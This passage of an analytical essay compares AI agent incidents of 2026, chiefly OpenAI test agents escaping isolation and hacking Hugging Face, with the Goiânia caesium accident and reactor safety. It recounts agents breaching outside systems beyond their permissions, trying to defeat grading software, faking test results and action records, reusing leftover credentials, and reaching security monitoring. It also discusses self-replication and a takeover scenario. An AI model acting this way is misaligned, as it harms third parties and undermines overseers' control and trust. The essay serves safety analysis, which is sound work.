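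They also distinguish "alignment", changing the model to make it less likely to do harm, from "control", putting restraints around it. They believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they do not consider control a solved problem, because more capable agents will need better restraints, which companies have to develop and then use.

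The most optimistic part of their case is that the public found out about this behaviour while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They see this as supporting their expectation that AI's dangers will develop gradually enough for society to respond. It is some evidence, but it covers only a few months and only the incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that was better at hiding its activity would produce fewer such warnings, even if it was more dangerous.

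The 2025 claim about deployment could still be true if "deployed" covered any agent running with access to tools. But deployment would then begin during training, and the claim would no longer be a reason to delay the main safeguards until publication.

### The caesium source at Goiânia

The law of intervening acts distinguishes a reactor accident from the misuse of a model, but that distinction does not extend to radioactive material and software in general. Some radioactive material does no harm for years until somebody interferes with it.

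Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left a treatment machine behind in the old ones. The machine contained 93 grams of caesium chloride in a steel capsule inside heavy shielding. The capsule held about 51 TBq of caesium-137, a 1,700th of the amount that escaped from Chernobyl and a fifteenth of the amount that puts an American government site in Category 2. The machine stayed in the partly ruined building for almost two years and is not known to have hurt anyone during that time.

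In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal removed the part that held the capsule, took it home and broke it open. They sold the pieces to a scrapyard, whose owner noticed that the powder inside glowed blue in the dark. He invited people to see it and gave grains to friends and relatives, some of whom rubbed it on their skin. His six-year-old niece handled it while eating. After about two weeks, his wife suspected the powder was making everyone ill and took what was left to a health office by bus.

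She and the girl died, as did two men who had worked at the scrapyard. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found that 249 were contaminated.

The caesium in the Goiânia capsule gave off only about 7 watts of heat, roughly as much as an LED bulb. The capsule could have sat in the ruins for decades without bursting from its own heat, so the caesium escaped only because someone opened it. An average Sellafield tank gives off nearly 4,000 times as much heat and would eventually boil without cooling. A model's weights on a disk are like the capsule in that someone must act before they can cause harm. A running agent is more like the tank, because a process already under way can breach the barrier without a further act.

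The scrap collectors acted freely and deliberately, but they did not know what they had found, so by Hart and Honoré's rule their act did not break the connection between the abandoned machine and the deaths. The Brazilian courts took a similar view, and in 1996 they convicted several people connected with the clinic of negligent homicide. If the collectors had known what the powder was and scattered it to hurt people, they would have borne most of the blame, although the clinic would still have been at fault for leaving the machine behind.

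Goiânia also shows that caesium, unlike a disk of model weights, can kill people who stand near it without touching it. Without its shielding, the source delivered about 4.6 sieverts an hour at a distance of one metre. An hour of that exposure would kill roughly half of the people who received it if they were not treated.

The disaster would probably not have happened if the people involved had understood what the powder was, because none of them wanted to hurt anyone. A clear warning would do much less to stop a thief who wants a model's weights because of what the model can do.

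## When agents used inside a developer affect outside systems

An agent already running on a developer's computers may be able to do harm without anyone outside the company, whereas stolen weights do harm only if the thief uses them. Researchers made this argument in 2025, when they had little evidence for it, and the incidents of 2026 tested it.

### The argument from 2025

Safety tests for products such as cars and toys happen before sale, which makes sense because the main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts these products with powerful AI models, which can also harm people who have never used them. METR describes three ways this could happen before public deployment. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them. Such agents might sabotage research,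 copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. METR thinks this could begin during training.

METR also noted that a developer can end any harm caused by using a model if it stops using it, but a thief can still take the weights as long as the developer keeps them. Testing a model just before publication is too late for either problem, so METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before many of their staff started using a model, and to monitor how staff used it. It pointed out that people who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

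A developer may also use a model to help build the next one. If the first model has a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice because they can't examine either model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full abilities.

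The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company never intended to release the research model. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, but some got past this isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could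 remove confidential information from their report, but they state where it removed anything important.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the software that marked their answers worked. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were from this group. The agents soon had a way of producing answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the marking software to catch them. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the software did not make the check they were trying to defeat. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, while a few refused and wrote that it was unethical.

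The dates show how many chances OpenAI had to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
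| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and announces it publicly |

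On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What they damaged

OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained login details, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a group of research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected.

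Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or software. The apparent lack of tampering probably limited the harm more than anything else, because developers worldwide download and run those files. A tampered file could have spread through existing connections, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. The agents did change some private code and propose a further change to it, but neither change reached a finished product.

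Hugging Face had detected the attack with its own AI tools and shut the agents out before OpenAI knew about it. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a Chinese model with published weights and finished the analysis in hours instead of days, so open publication helped the defenders in this case.

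The harm was real but far below a catastrophe, and much smaller than the harm from CrowdStrike's update or WannaCry.

### Similar cases elsewhere

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers most of the main ones:

| Developer | What its agents did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
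| Meta | Broke into one company | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI | Got into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |

The Medicare website held only totals for spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not seen any personal information. Some of Anthropic's cases did more harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that one model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records, and that another uploaded a malicious program that real computers installed. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version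 of a model read someone's personal information after trying and failing to abort its task.

At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the models were taking hacking tests and had been told to break into something. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the test computers were mistakenly connected to the real internet. The security firm Irregular ran the tests at Meta and Google, and it traced Meta's incident to a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. So one supplier's faulty set-up affected at least two competing developers, much as one flood disabled several reactors at Fukushima.

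Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. If each run had carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident would have been 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 percent. The runs were not really independent, because many may have shared the same faulty connection. Still, a developer testing at this scale should expect even very rare failures.

Deliberately reduced safeguards explain some of these incidents. OpenAI had reduced them for the Hugging Face test, and *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes government tests that were also permissive. In those tests, the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real systems, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software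 maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model from this attack, even by telling it that the people were real.

But some agents went beyond their permissions during ordinary tasks. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one that found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet in June and used it to buy something it needed for its task. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. OpenAI's public list now has 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and the company often took months to find or publish them. In July, an Anthropic model that was practising on randomly chosen websites submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

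On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent test results. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Reports also rise when more people look for incidents, so the increase is weak evidence that agents are behaving worse.

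### What the agents needed

No human chose Hugging Face as a target, so the attack happened without the harmful human choice that one reading of step 2 requires. Two of METR's 2025 predictions also hold up fairly well, because the agents pursued goals their developer had not given them and began doing so during training. However, the agents recruited other agents rather than human supporters.

The agents needed an internet connection and outside systems with weaknesses they could exploit, and little happened where these were missing. The Associated Press reports that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Unidentified agents also failed to get into a Canadian government website in May and June. Transluce, a research laboratory that discovered both attempts, thought the Canadian one resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not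 confidently attribute it to them.

Companies can defend their computers against an agent, whereas farmers can't protect pasture from fallout. But some computers are poorly protected, and an agent needs only one weak target. The people who run those targets may not know that a developer is testing anything.

### Stopping agents and shutting down a reactor

When something goes wrong at a reactor, its operators usually find out quickly, but the fuel keeps producing decay heat after they shut the reactor down. OpenAI's agents would have stopped when their computers were shut down, but the people who could have done that did not know about the attack.

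The attack had largely died down by the time OpenAI noticed it. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of the agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. OpenAI did not learn of the attack for another week, so it could not have ended those runs in response.

OpenAI also took some time to find everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, it had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more version still running. A developer may be running many versions of a model for different teams, whereas a reactor has one core in a known place.

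Some effects also outlasted the agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found login credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Switching the agents off also did not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI's repair of its internal service in early July wiped out the agents' message board, but by 8 July, agents whose model had trained while the old board existed had set up another one. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

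That learned behaviour is the closest thing to a stored hazard in the incident. It stays in the weights after a shutdown and can reappear when someone runs the model again. Unlike decay heat, it has no effect while the model is off, so the developer can keep the model off for as long as the investigation takes.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from accessing one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers, so a half-hour response would have been quick enough. It would help less against a fault that spreads within minutes, as CrowdStrike's did. OpenAI wants its systems to eventually stop the most dangerous activity automatically, as reactors do when they shut themselves down.

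Any such arrangement depends on staff being alerted. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on this test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring partly using what it learned from the incident. Unlike a reactor core, agents may also seek access to the alarms and interfere with them. The secrets they could read at OpenAI included login details for part of its security monitoring.

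After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested new safeguards on smaller ones. In September, it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns. These pauses were expensive and delayed OpenAI's research.

### Copies running somewhere else

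Switching off the developer's computers would not stop a model that had copied itself to somebody else's. OpenAI lists data, code and login details as the losses from July, but not weights. Still, the agents controlled some research computers for a time, so it is reasonable to ask whether a model could copy itself to outside computers.

The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying its weights, installing them on a new computer and keeping the copy running. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent. The institute ran these tests in controlled settings and doubted that the models would succeed under real conditions. It also had no evidence that they would try without being told to.

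A 60 percent success rate on separate tasks implies a lower chance of escaping, because an escape requires several steps to succeed in the same attempt. If it takes four steps and each works 60 percent of the time, all four work in 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, of attempts. Twenty independent attempts would then have about a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The 94 percent figure is much less reliable, because the attempts would probably run into the same obstacles. For example, if no model can keep a copy running for long, even a thousand attempts would all fail at that step.

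The 2026 record adds a little evidence from outside the laboratory. The agent that spent someone's cryptocurrency had obtained money without permission, one of the skills on the institute's list. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency. Neither agent appears to have been trying to copy itself, and buying one item is much easier than paying for a server every month.

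Cost may be the most practical obstacle to the spread of an escaped model. The eight-chip server that a large model needs costs about $175,000 a year, assuming a rent of $20 an hour. An escaped model would multiply like a virus only if each copy could, on average, pay for or take over more than one further server before somebody shut it down. This is hard today, but it would be easier for smaller models with the same abilities.

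### Early warning or ordinary security failure

Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more alarmed after seeing the evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) said she felt the attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating that models were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside a developer. These copies could recruit each new model and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Eventually, they might control the company and, through it, the governments and armed forces that had come to depend on its AI.

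This is the clearest published route from an accident at one AI developer to a worldwide catastrophe. Unlike in a reactor accident, the danger grows inside the site for a long time while the company keeps supplying it with electricity and chips. It also requires many people to hand over important work to AI in the meantime. Any of them could refuse, but they might have no reason to if the agents hid what they were doing. In July, the agents were trying to fool marking software rather than people, and were fairly easy to catch once someone looked. But about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, so people can't assume such records are accurate.

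Many security specialists see a more familiar problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attackers used known methods with new speed and autonomy, and that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating any computer that runs untrusted code. OpenAI's own figures give this view some support. In a later experiment, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times less likely when the same kind of test used the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. Hugging Face caught the intruders, and OpenAI repaired its systems and published a long account of its mistakes.

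"Caught and corrected" is still a generous description of 2026 as a whole. OpenAI missed warnings in May and June, and its agents got back on the internet by another route within days after it repaired the damage in July. Australia did not hear about the Medicare website for three months. Google's case might have stayed secret if a newspaper had not asked about it. Legal oversight also fell short. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never published it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 American state attorneys general had to write to the company for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

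Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether they are right, because the worst cases happened where basic controls were missing or switched off. Those cases show that developers can fail to use precautions they already have, which is worrying, but they don't show that the precautions would have failed.

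Three Mile Island was also a serious warning from an accident that the containment building kept small. American operators learned a good deal from it, yet seven years later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in a country with a different reactor design and institutions. Repairs at OpenAI may likewise do little for a developer that has not had such a public failure. An attack by fully monitored agents in a correctly set up test environment would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's view than another test mistakenly connected to the internet.
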